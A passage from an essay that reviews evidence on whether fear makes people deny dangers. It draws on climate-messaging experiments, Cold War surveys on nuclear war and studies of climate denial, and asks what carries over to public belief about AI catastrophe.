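In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change people's beliefs about justice instead of just measuring them. They recruited 45 people online from 15 American cities. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", while the rest unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". After an alarming message about climate change, the first group was more sceptical than the second.

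These experiments best fit the idea that people reject a danger because it is too terrible, but they are weak evidence. The second experiment had 22 or 23 people in each group, which gave it only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. It also used sentence-unscrambling to influence people's thinking, and psychologists have failed to replicate the results of several well-known experiments that did the same. The first experiment was larger and didn't use unscrambling, but its main result is a difference between kinds of student, which takes many more people to establish than a simple difference between two articles.

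The hopeful article also differed from the dire one in content as well as tone. It told students that technology might solve the problem, and a student who distrusts environmentalists might find a warning more credible from a writer who also discusses remedies. Either the possible solution or the added credibility could make the hopeful article more convincing, even if fear had no effect.

The explanation that Feinberg and Willer favour doesn't require fear either. Someone who believes that the world is just has a reason, though a poor one, to expect that billions of innocent people won't die. That person could calmly conclude that the warning is wrong, just as someone who trusts a friend doubts a rumour about him. AI catastrophe would be at least as unjust as climate change, since almost none of its victims would have helped to build the AI. People with strong just-world beliefs might therefore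 doubt it, but a campaigner who told them they were afraid would be mistaken.

### A test in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger test. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature, with about 5,000 people in each group. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to try to provoke negative emotions. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and willingness to do a tedious task that paid for real trees.

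Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity", which is close to the kind of belief at issue with AI. None of the interventions detectably lowered average belief, and the most successful raised it by only 2.3 points. The effect of the doom-laden message on belief was therefore between roughly zero and a very small increase. Most people already believed in climate change, with an average score of 85.7, so belief had more room to fall than to rise.

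The same message had its largest effect on people's willingness to share information, which it increased by 12.1%, more than any other intervention did. It had this effect even among people who generally didn't believe in climate change. People may share a frightening claim because it is striking, without becoming surer that it is true.

The message also seems to have made people plant fewer trees. To earn a tree, they had to search a page of numbers for certain combinations, and they could complete up to eight pages. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which would mean that it demoralized people without making them disbelieve. But the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. Planting also fell when the intervention was meant to make climate change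 feel close, or asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future.

Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, the doom-laden message appeared to reduce support for climate policies, which was the closest result to a backfire on opinion. They could have been reacting defensively, or been irritated by what looked like propaganda. This result is less certain than the overall averages because the researchers had to estimate what people in the intervention groups had believed beforehand.

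### When does a warning lose belief?

Feinberg and Willer's two experiments, with 142 people in total, are the clearest cases of a warning lowering belief in the danger it describes. In the first, belief fell only among students who strongly believed that the world is just. The 63-country test didn't repeat those experiments, and its average could hide a loss of belief in one group if belief rose in another. But if dire warnings commonly made people deny a danger, the effect should have appeared among the about 5,000 people in that test who read one.

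A frightening message may also lose some support if its arguments are weak. In one of two experiments by Meijnders and colleagues (2001), a more frightening message improved attitudes when its arguments were strong and seemed to worsen them when its arguments were weak. In the other, it helped about equally in both cases. The groups were small, but frightened readers may well examine the reasons offered more closely. If those reasons are poor, readers are right to doubt them, and fear has only led them to look more carefully.

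The best support for Witte's account comes from a different intervention in the 63-country test, one that presented collective action as effective. It raised belief in climate change even among people who had started out as sceptics, as we would expect if some of them had been denying the danger because they felt helpless. They may also have changed their minds because learning that governments once acted together on a scientific warning, and that it worked, gave them more reason to trust such warnings.

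But the intervention that most raised belief in climate change made it feel closer in place and time, and it raised belief among sceptics too. If sceptics had disbelieved because climate change was too frightening, making it feel closer should have made them more doubtful. Perhaps they had found the danger too remote to take seriously, as many people seem to find extinction by AI.

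## How did people respond to the threat of nuclear war?

Nuclear war is the closest earlier case of a man-made danger that threatened almost everyone. In surveys during the Cold War, most Americans accepted that a nuclear war could happen and expected to die if it did, even though some psychiatrists and activists claimed that the public had gone numb because the danger was too terrible to face. Most people just didn't think about nuclear war very often, and hardly any of them tried to prevent it.

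### Numbness and despair

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima for his book *Death in Life* (1968). Many had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, though they could clearly see what was happening around them. Lifton called this "psychic numbing". It may have helped people keep going amid horrors they could do nothing about.

By the early 1980s Lifton was arguing that Americans who had never been near a nuclear explosion had also gone numb to nuclear weapons. The activist Joanna Macy similarly thought people were suppressing their despair, and Interhelp, a network she was closely associated with, ran workshops where they could express it.

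Lifton's original claim rested on long conversations with people who had lived through a nuclear attack, but he had much less evidence about everyone else. According to the psychologist Susan Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), he drew on literature and on the visions of a few individuals, such as Dag Hammarskjöld, the United Nations Secretary-General, who had "dreams of doom". Lifton thought such people were sensitive to something that others had become numb to, but they may simply have been unusual.

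Macy's view seems to have rested largely on what people said in workshops. *Scared stiff* (1986), an advice article for peace activists in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, shared her view but acknowledged that most participants were already at least slightly involved in the antinuclear movement. People who gave up half a day to talk about nuclear despair probably felt some, but people who didn't attend may not have.

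The same article concedes that inactive adults "acknowledge little fear", but treats this as unsurprising because nobody could stand to be afraid all the time. On that reasoning, calm people have buried their terror and terrified people have failed to, so no survey could count against the theory of numbness.

Even if Lifton was right about Americans, numbing differs from denial because a numb person still knows about the danger. Priya, for example, puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 15% and feels nothing. People also confused the two during the Cold War. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote a magazine article about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) quotes his warning about a tendency "to put it out of our minds". Sagan said psychiatrists called this denial, but he was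 describing avoidance.

### What ordinary people believed, felt and did

Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies from 1945 to the mid-1980s, mostly surveys of American adults. She found that people's beliefs about nuclear war, their feelings about it and their actions didn't match one another.

In a 1983 Gallup poll, about a quarter of Americans called a nuclear war within ten years very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest called it very likely or had no opinion. A sample in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war over a lifetime at one in three on average, and a sample in Chicago put it at one in two.

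People also became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war as the weapons became more powerful. About 40% rated their own chances of survival as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did by 1983. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, but by the 1980s people no longer believed this. If fear generally made people reject bad news about nuclear war, more of them should have continued to believe they would survive.

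People gave themselves roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most said they didn't think about it often, and the typical adult worried about it seldom or relatively little. When researchers asked what emotions came to mind, the typical person did mention fear, terror and worry. Fiske and two colleagues asked people by telephone to describe how they imagined a nuclear war, and the answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete detail. One person said, "All the beautiful things will be gone." Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human suffering.

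Although 77% of people supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, most didn't write to their representatives, sign petitions, or join or give money to antinuclear groups.

Americans also rarely named nuclear war when pollsters asked an open question about the most important problem. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examined why. An open question measures what comes to mind first, though, and its wording can matter. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick later found that people rarely mentioned global warming or the environment when asked one version of the question, but these were the most common answers when people were asked about the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop it. So someone who answers "unemployment" may still believe in a larger danger.

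These surveys can't rule out wishful thinking about the odds. Nobody knew the true probability of a nuclear war, so we can't say whether one in three was too low, and some people who said one in three might have said one in two if the prospect had frightened them less. The experiments with striped patterns suggest that wishes have more influence when the evidence is unclear. Everyone had seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima, while the chance of another attack was guesswork, so any bias should have appeared in people's estimates of that chance. But even if bias lowered their estimates, people who expected a one-in-three chance of nuclear war weren't in denial in the sense campaigners usually mean.

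The nuclear surveys show that people can believe in a terrible danger and carry on with their lives. But AI catastrophe may be easier to deny. Few people doubted that nuclear weapons existed or could destroy cities, whereas many doubt that AI could ever kill everyone.

### Activists and survivalists

Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983) compared ordinary people with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who prepared for nuclear war by building shelters or storing food. Drawing on their work and several other studies, Fiske described typical members of the three groups roughly like this:

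| | Ordinary people | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is nuclear war? | Possible, but fairly unlikely within ten years | Probably more likely than ordinary people think | Relatively likely |
| Can citizens prevent it? | No | Yes | No |
| Could they survive it? | No | No | Yes |
| How much do they worry? | Little | More | Little |

The activists worried more than other people and also thought nuclear war more likely. *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (Darland, 1985), a smaller study, found similar differences between 34 activists in Michigan and 59 other people, most of them students in a course on social movements. Not every study found that activists gave higher odds. The activists' higher estimates may also have caused their worry, rather than the reverse.

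Activists were also unusual in believing that citizens could make a difference. Ordinary Americans felt helpless, but they still thought there was a substantial chance of nuclear war. In Witte's model, frightened people who feel helpless control their fear instead of the danger. If ordinary Americans did this, most of them seem to have done it by thinking about something else.

People could relieve their fear of a danger by believing they would survive it, without denying that the danger is real. The survivalists thought nuclear war was likely and that nobody could stop it, yet they didn't report being worried, perhaps because they expected to live through it. Some of them may have believed they would survive because the belief was comforting.

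Hamilton and colleagues sorted people into a wider range of types in a preliminary survey in 1985. One type, the "romanticists", believed that human goodness would prevent nuclear war and reported little anxiety. They most closely resemble, in this research, people who disbelieve because they are afraid, though they may have been calm because they sincerely trusted other people. "Altruistic fatalists" were also low in anxiety, but they thought nuclear war was quite possible and couldn't be prevented. They meant to spend the time they had working for the good of humanity.

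### The night of *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war and its aftermath. Researchers across the country had prepared surveys. The broadcast gave them a rare chance to study how a large part of the population responded to a vivid depiction of a danger it already believed in.

According to Fiske's summary of the studies, people thought about nuclear war more after the film and were far less likely to say that they put the threat out of their minds. The extra attention faded after several weeks. People also became more pessimistic about what would follow a war, including the food supply, medical care and their own survival. Some reported more worry, especially those with less education, although the studies' results differed for some emotions. Many of these changes also occurred among people who hadn't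 watched the film, probably because newspapers and television had covered it so much.

Watching *The Day After* didn't change people's opinions about policy. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned a national sample on the evening of the broadcast, 510 people before the film and 418 after it. They found no transformation in views of nuclear war or defence, and the only surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan. More than a dozen other reports also found no effect on policy preferences. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze was already high, so it had limited room to grow, and the film didn't argue for any particular policy.

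Researchers disagreed about whether the film changed people's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, the most relevant result here. Fiske concluded that it had essentially no effect. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and reported in *Fallout From The Day After* that these estimates did change. They described the overall reaction as depressive. People felt less able to influence events, thought they were less likely to survive a war and had less desire to survive one. They don't seem to have protected themselves by deciding the film was unrealistic. Viewers were also more likely to say they intended to take antinuclear action, even though people in general felt less effective.

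However, the film may not have been frightening enough to test the effect of fear. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) describes a random telephone survey of parents the night after the broadcast, in which the film turned out to be "not very upsetting overall". The film was also about what a nuclear war would be like rather than how likely one was, so viewers had no particular reason to change their estimates.

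The longer trend is also hard to interpret. Powell finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when *The Day After* and Sagan's article appeared, so these two alarming pictures of nuclear war didn't start the decline. The decline may mean that people could bear no more fear and had begun to shut the danger out, but Powell argues that their fears of apocalypse also depended on more immediate matters, such as unemployment and the economy.

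### Avoidance, or just inattention?

Most people accepted that the danger was real but seldom thought about it, which fits avoidance much better than denial. However, people also seldom think about many things that don't upset them, so those who rarely thought about nuclear war may have been busy with other things rather than avoiding the subject.

There are some signs that people avoided thinking about the threat. After the film, fewer people said they put it out of their minds, which implies that some had been doing so before. On the other hand, tens of millions chose to watch a film that the press had spent weeks describing as traumatic, and people who contacted antinuclear groups afterwards mostly wanted information. Americans still seem willing to learn about the subject. In a more recent survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, only 30% said they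 were at least somewhat familiar with their country's nuclear weapons policy, but a majority wanted to know more.

Believers in psychic numbing could reasonably object that a telephone survey can't detect fear that people hide even from themselves. In-depth clinical interviews did find deep worry about nuclear war in some people, but many of them were activists or patients of therapists known for their peace work. Fiske thought answering the question would take long interviews with a representative sample, which nobody seemed to have done by 1986. She also suspected that researchers who worried about nuclear war found it hard to believe that other people didn't. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, and people who worry about AI are presumably prone to it too.

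A study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, which Powell describes, comes closer to testing whether fear affects belief. They analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and separated two attitudes that researchers had usually combined. "Nuclear concern" meant worrying often about nuclear war. "Nuclear despair" meant thinking that nuclear or biological annihilation was likely and that the human race probably wouldn't survive. The two attitudes were uncorrelated.

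Students who worried most often should have despaired the least if worry made them deny the danger, or the most if it made the danger seem greater. Worry and despair were not correlated, which suggests that fear had no consistent effect on belief, though opposite effects in different students could have cancelled out.

Despairing students were also more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life, and they took less interest in politics. This fits poorly with the idea that people disbelieve in a catastrophe because believing in it would demoralize them, since the more demoralized students were more inclined to expect it. Their unhappiness may have made them pessimistic about everything, or their pessimism about the world may have made them unhappy.

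### Was it reasonable not to think about it?

Fiske thought that ordinary people's inaction might be rational. If one citizen's efforts have no effect on whether there is a nuclear war, then worrying about it upsets her and achieves nothing. Most people also think little about politics, so their silence about nuclear war needs no special explanation. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, similarly traced inaction to a sense that individual action doesn't matter. They added that when people see no difference between the results of acting and not acting, they may also fail to recognize real threats. If so, feeling helpless could make people less aware of a danger even when fear plays no part.

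How much this excuses people depends partly on whether they consider other people's lives. Suppose a letter to the president would lower the chance of nuclear war by one in a hundred million. It would improve the writer's own safety too little to be worth the price of a stamp. But if the war would kill 230 million Americans, the letter would save 2.3 lives on average, which is worth an evening's work. The letter might have no effect, though. Fiske pointed out that nobody knew whether citizens could help prevent a nuclear war.

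Believing that one is powerless might also be a comfort. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that people who feel powerless try not to think about nuclear war, and that people who don't want to think about it have a reason to feel powerless. Wishful thinking would then affect people's beliefs about their own influence but not their estimate of the danger. This is plausible, but the surveys show only that people felt powerless, not that they wanted to. Many ordinary citizens during the Cold War were probably just right that they had little influence over the superpowers.

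### Nuclear fear since the Cold War

Later research hasn't settled much of this. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 suitable studies published since the end of the Cold War, many of them one-off projects with little connection to each other.

Recent polls suggest that many Americans still believe in the danger. In a YouGov poll, 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37% thought it was not. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* reports an October 2024 survey of 1,000 adults in which about 32% thought a nuclear war was likely within three years, half thought it unlikely and 19% didn't know.

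Other polls measure concern about nuclear war, not how likely people think it is. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 69% of 2,538 adults surveyed in the year Russia invaded Ukraine were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war in the next five years. Someone could reasonably be concerned even if they put the chance at 2%.

In the 1980s, Fiske found that people's beliefs about nuclear war varied surprisingly little with their politics. But in the YouGov poll, 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought a nuclear war was likely. Republicans presumably don't fear dying in a nuclear war more than Democrats do, so fear of death is unlikely to explain the gap.

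## Is climate change denial driven by fear, or by ideology and identity?

Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity caused recent warming. Yet in a 2019 Pew survey, 20% of American adults said humans had played little or no part in it, and another 30% said humans had played only a partial role, as Stoetzer and Zimmermann report in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (2024). Researchers have studied this gap more than any other case of people rejecting a global danger. Political party, values and trust in scientists all help predict who believes in climate change. There is much less evidence that fear makes people disbelieve in it, though fear and guilt may help explain why many believers rarely think about it.

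### A warm winter in Norway

The best-known account of how people defend themselves psychologically against climate change is the sociologist Kari Norgaard's book *Living in Denial* (2011). She spent the winter of 2000–2001 in a rural community in western Norway, which she called "Bygdaby", where hardly anyone denied climate change. Snow came very late that year, the ski area had to open with artificial snow, and the lake didn't freeze hard enough for ice fishing. People remarked on the strange weather and often connected it with climate change, but they seldom raised the subject at political meetings or changed how they lived.

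Norgaard concluded that climate change made people feel afraid, helpless and guilty, and that they avoided these feelings through shared habits of conversation. They made a joke and moved on, or said that Norway was a small country and America was worse. She called this "implicatory denial", the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for accepting a fact while ignoring what it implies. This is avoidance rather than denial in the strict sense. The people of Bygdaby resemble Owen, who mutes the topic of AI on his phone, or Luis, who believes in the danger and does nothing.

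Norgaard knew the town well, but she studied only one, in a country that had grown rich by selling oil, where guilt may matter more than elsewhere. Silence is also hard to interpret. Some of her neighbours may have been suppressing dread, while others may have thought the weather was a dull subject or that a town meeting couldn't do anything about it.

Psychologists have tried to measure such defences with questionnaires. Wullenkord and Reese (2021), for example, asked people whether they avoided the subject, played down the damage or excused their own part in it. People who did more of this behaved in less climate-friendly ways. But someone who calmly believes that climate change is a minor problem would also say that others exaggerate the damage, and would see no reason to give up flying. Researchers can't call those answers a way of coping unless they know the person was distressed.

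### When the danger comes closer

If people deny climate change to escape fear, a nearby flood or wildfire should make them deny it more, because the danger is now harder to ignore. If fear raises belief instead, the disaster should make them more convinced that climate change is real.

Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), in *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, reviewed this research and found little evidence that extreme weather either narrows or widens the gap between the parties. People search online for information about climate change after unusual heat, but only for a few days. Extreme weather seems to affect beliefs mainly in studies that ask people whether it harmed them. Studies that use weather records or how close people lived to a disaster tend to find little or no effect. This may be because people who already worry about climate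 change are more likely to notice harm and blame it on climate change.

There are exceptions. Republicans directly affected by a hurricane in North Carolina moved closer to Democrats in how threatening they thought climate change was. But the most politically engaged and strongly partisan Republicans became more sceptical. Fear alone doesn't easily explain this, since the same storm affected both groups, but the strong partisans had more invested in their party's position.

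Another study, which used smartphone location data from Florida, found that in 2017 people in Republican-leaning areas were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow a hurricane evacuation advisory than people in Democratic-leaning areas. This gap hadn't existed in earlier hurricanes. It may have appeared because Republicans came to trust official warnings less, since their fear of drowning can hardly have changed so quickly.

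*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned each of 935 climate sceptics one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or one of two control articles. The climate articles moved the sceptics' attitudes towards the evidence by a tiny 0.072 standard deviations overall, and raised their sense that climate change was urgent by 0.230 standard deviations. If the sceptics had been protecting themselves from fear, they should have resisted the belief that climate change was urgent most strongly. As in the 63-country test, reading about the danger didn't make people more doubtful on average.

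### Defending the way things are

Some psychologists think people deny climate change because it threatens their confidence in the society they live in. According to system justification theory, people want to see the institutions they depend on as fair and legitimate. Climate change makes this harder because it implies that ordinary industry and commerce are doing enormous harm.

Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith found in 2010 that people who were more inclined to justify the existing system were also more likely to deny environmental problems. This inclination statistically accounted for much of the link between conservatism and denial. The researchers then told some participants that protecting the environment was patriotic and would preserve the American way of life. Among these participants, a stronger inclination to justify the system was no longer associated with less support for environmental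 action.

The first result is only a correlation, and people who think society works well may sincerely expect it to cope with a warmer climate. The patriotic message is better evidence because the researchers varied it themselves, but the result concerned support for action more than belief in the danger. *Meta-analysing the association between social dominance orientation* combines results from 53 samples, but it also relies on correlations. It links environmental attitudes to two related outlooks, a preference for some groups to dominate others and a preference for authority and conformity.

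This explanation is the closest of the rivals to fear, because people who defend the system may be protecting their peace of mind. But they are threatened by the thought that their society is at fault, which they could have without picturing their own deaths. Someone could also believe that an asteroid was about to destroy the world without blaming the economy.

### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this on climate change, air pollution and crime in *Solution Aversion*. According to HuffPost (2014), they argued that climate denial comes from "fear of the specific solutions", not fear of the problem.

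Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the main experiment. Republicans and Democrats read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a policy of government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated a free-market approach, such as new green technology.

When the proposed policy was regulation, 22% of Republicans said that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed. When the policy relied on the free market, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In a separate experiment on crime, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Disliking a remedy therefore seems to affect how people on the left judge a problem too.

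A 33-point gap is very large for an experiment like this, and it probably exaggerates the true effect. Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, counting both parties. If 60 were Republicans, with 30 considering each policy, the margin of error on the gap would be about 23 points either way.

Republicans may also have inferred the speaker's politics from the policy. A warning that comes with a carbon tax sounds as though a Democrat wrote it, so a Republican who distrusts Democrats on the environment might discount the warning even without disliking the tax. The same Republican might trust a warning more if it came from someone who also praises free markets.

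Surveys can't show whether people doubt climate change because they dislike climate policy, or dislike the policy because they doubt climate change. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked people about their belief in climate change and their support for either a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit carbon. Belief and support were much more closely correlated among Republicans than among Democrats, but Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that either could have caused the other.

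A newer study avoids some of this difficulty by separating the danger from the politics around it. In *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. Half answered questions about adapting to extreme weather, and the other half answered the same questions with a few added words attributing the weather to human-induced climate change. Everyone then answered questions about reducing climate change itself.

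The Republicans were more favourable to adapting to extreme weather than to preventing climate change, and more favourable still when the questions about adapting didn't mention climate change. This was true of their beliefs and the policies they supported, but not of their intentions, and was most pronounced among strong partisans.

Fear of the danger does not easily explain these results. The questions about adapting were about whether harm from extreme weather was getting worse, which is the frightening part of climate change for anyone who lives near a coast or a dry forest. Many Republicans seem to have accepted this danger more readily than its cause, which implies new taxes and regulation and which their party disputes.

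### Party, values and trust

The broadest comparison of what predicts belief in climate change comes from Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*. They combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries, and calculated the average correlation between belief and each of 27 other measures. These are some of their results:

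| Measure | Correlation with belief in climate change |
|---|---|
| Seeing the environment as fragile | .49 |
| Trust in scientists | .37 |
| Thinking that scientists agree | .35 |
| Intending to vote for a more left-wing party | .30 |
| Knowing more facts about the subject | .25 |
| More education | .12 |
| Having experienced extreme weather | .05 |
| Hierarchical values | −.26 |
| Individualistic values | −.28 |
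| Free-market ideology | −.30 |

Belief correlated about twice as strongly with party as with general left-right ideology (.15), which suggests that belonging to a party matters as well as having conservative opinions. But no single measure comes close to determining what people believe. A correlation of .30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in belief, and extreme weather accounts for well under 1%. The strongest result, for seeing the environment as fragile, is partly a matter of definition, because people who hold that view have already accepted much of the case for worrying about the climate.

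Hornsey and colleagues did not include fear among their 27 measures. They also left out how risky people thought climate change was, because someone who rates its risks has usually already accepted that it exists. Their results show that ideology matters, but can't show that it matters more than fear.

The link between ideology and climate scepticism also varies between countries. In a 2018 paper, *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations*, Hornsey, Harris and Fielding compared the United States with 24 other countries and found that the link between conservatism and scepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States. If conservatives were naturally more prone to deny a frightening danger, we would expect the link to vary less between countries.

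The same paper points to another global danger, the damage that chemicals called CFCs did to the ozone layer. Chemical companies and some politicians tried to cast doubt on the science, but no popular movement of "ozone sceptics" emerged, even though the threat of skin cancer made ozone loss frightening. The issue didn't become part of conservative identity, and replacing the chemicals in fridges and spray cans required much smaller changes from people than giving up fossil fuels.

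Group identity can affect belief because people may lose friends for holding the wrong opinion. Imagine a man who sells pickup trucks in a conservative town. If he is wrong about the climate, his mistake has no noticeable effect on it. If he starts telling customers that trucks are ruining the planet, he may lose business and stop getting invited to barbecues. He has a good reason to think as his neighbours do, even though everyone would be better off if people followed the science. Fear may play a part, but he would be afraid of how his neighbours would react rather than of climate change.

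*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation against the idea that people doubt climate change because they don't understand it. The study tested about 1,500 American adults on their knowledge of science and skill with numbers, measured their cultural values, and asked how much risk climate change posed. People who knew more science were very slightly less concerned (r = −.05), and so were people who were better with numbers (r = −.09).

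These averages combine two groups that differed greatly. Egalitarian people who favoured looking after one another tended to be more concerned if they knew more science, while hierarchical, individualistic people tended to be less concerned. The two groups therefore disagreed most among the people best able to understand the evidence. In *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, Kahan told Science News that cultural identity disposed people to find evidence convincing or unconvincing.

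Kahan's explanation is plausible, because people who are good at reasoning should be good at finding reasons to keep the opinions they share with their friends. But the study recorded what people thought at one point in time and didn't vary anyone's motives. People who know more science may also have read more about climate change, in publications that suit their values.

### Twenty dollars and an excuse

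Stoetzer and Zimmermann tried to give people a motive for denial and see whether it changed what they believed. They worked from the common idea that people who fly often or drive large cars find it easier to live with themselves if they doubt that humans are warming the planet. The journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they had no reason to search for a publishable result afterwards.

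In May and June 2023, they recruited 4,000 American adults who were broadly representative of the country in age, sex, income, region and education. The first comparison, which involved about 1,600 of them, worked like this:

1. Half the participants learned that a climate charity was due to receive $20, and that they could take the money for themselves instead. The other half could only choose how to divide $20 between two climate charities.
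2. Everyone then faced a question they hadn't expected. They had to guess how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming.
3. A computer picked one participant in ten and carried out one of that person's decisions. An accurate guess could earn up to $4, so people had a reason to give their honest opinion.

The researchers expected higher guesses from the group that could take $20 from a climate charity, because people who had just taken the money would feel better if scientists were unsure about climate change. About 41% of that group took it, but the group's average guess was lower than the other group's (33.3 scientists compared with 35.6), a difference that could have been due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5.3 scientists to a rise of 0.8, so any average shift towards denial was probably very small. By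 comparison, among people who couldn't take the money, Republicans' guesses were 13 scientists higher than Democrats'.

Two other comparisons also found no clear difference. In one, participants chose between a video that followed the science and one that played down climate change. About 50% of those who could take the $20 chose the misleading video, compared with 51% of those who couldn't. In the other, some people knew before deciding about the money that they would be able to choose the misleading video. They took the money 44% of the time, compared with 41% for people who didn't know. This difference could also have been chance.

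Participants probably didn't just misunderstand the questions. Republicans chose the misleading video more often than Democrats did (60% versus 39% among people who couldn't take the money), so most participants could probably tell what sort of video it was.

The average might hide two opposite effects. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that people who turned down the money may have become more conscious of climate change, which would have lowered their guesses and offset any self-deception among people who took it. They found some signs of this, but only in an analysis they hadn't planned.

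This experiment is good evidence against one popular theory of climate denial, but it tested guilt rather than fear, since participants didn't have to think about dangers like drowning or famine. The motive for denial was also weak and brief. Keeping $20 may not make someone feel guilty enough to need an excuse, the way thirty years of working on oil rigs might. Participants also guessed what scientists believed, which isn't quite the same as stating their own beliefs.

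Stoetzer and Zimmermann think identity might explain denial better. In the University of Bonn's *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers?* (2024), Zimmermann says they found some indications that denying human-made warming is part of certain groups' political identity. This evidence is slight, because although Democrats and Republicans appeared to respond in opposite directions to the chance of taking the money, neither response was clearly different from zero (P = .09 for Democrats and .22 for Republicans). The 13-point gap between the parties is much clearer, but it could exist even if people weren't protecting an identity.

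### When honest people trust different sources

Most studies of motivated reasoning about climate change show that people with different politics respond differently to the same evidence. In 2019, James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out that people who only want to be accurate would also respond differently if they trusted different sources.

Suppose Ruth and Dan both think there is a 50% chance that humans are warming the planet. A panel of scientists then reports that they are. Ruth believes such a panel would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so the report should multiply her odds by 9 and raise her estimate to 90%. Dan thinks that scientists get more funding when they sound alarmed. He believes the panel would say so 60% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false, so the report multiplies his odds by only 1.2 and raises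 his estimate to about 55%.

After three independent reports, Ruth's odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, so she is almost certain. Dan's are about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. They began in complete agreement, read the same reports and reasoned correctly from what they believed about scientists. Neither wanted a particular answer, yet they are now more than 35 percentage points apart.

This might explain Kahan's result too. People who know more science have probably read more reports, so differences in trust have had more chances to make their opinions diverge. It also fits the relatively strong correlation between belief in climate change and trust in scientists. In a 2018 study by Josh Pasek, which Bayes and colleagues describe, 72% of strong Republicans recognized that scientists thought humans were causing climate change, but only 36% thought so themselves. Many of them apparently knew about the scientific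 consensus and disbelieved it, rather than avoiding it.

Experiments that change the apparent source of an argument have the same difficulty. Druckman and two colleagues gave people arguments for and against drilling for oil in the United States. Both Republicans and Democrats rated an argument as weaker when told it came from the other party. This could reflect party loyalty, but a voter who thinks the other party often misleads people also has an honest reason to be suspicious of its arguments.

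What people want to believe may also affect whom they trust. Dan may have decided that scientists are dishonest because they kept telling him things he didn't want to hear. Druckman and McGrath's objection doesn't rule this out, but it means researchers need to show where the distrust came from before they can call it denial.

The best evidence that motives matter comes from studies of what people choose to read. In an experiment by Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart (2018), people could choose between one article on climate change and five on other subjects. Conservative Republicans avoided the climate article more than liberal Democrats did. Distrust can't fully explain this, because a reader who wanted the truth could have opened the article and judged it. But conservatives may also have been bored by a subject they considered settled.

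In their 2026 review, Bayes and colleagues conclude that partisan motives shape opinions about climate change. They also think researchers need more direct tests of which motive is at work, and more studies that follow the same people over time. Whether fear produces denial is still unsettled, because nobody has run a large enough study that varies how much people fear climate change while keeping their information, their party and the proposed remedy the same.

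### What carries over to AI?

Doubting AI catastrophe is much more reasonable than doubting climate change. Climate scientists have measured the warming and nearly all agree on its cause, so anyone who rejects their conclusion has to explain why so many experts are wrong. Experts on AI disagree widely about whether it will cause human extinction, so a person could easily side with the sceptics without being afraid.

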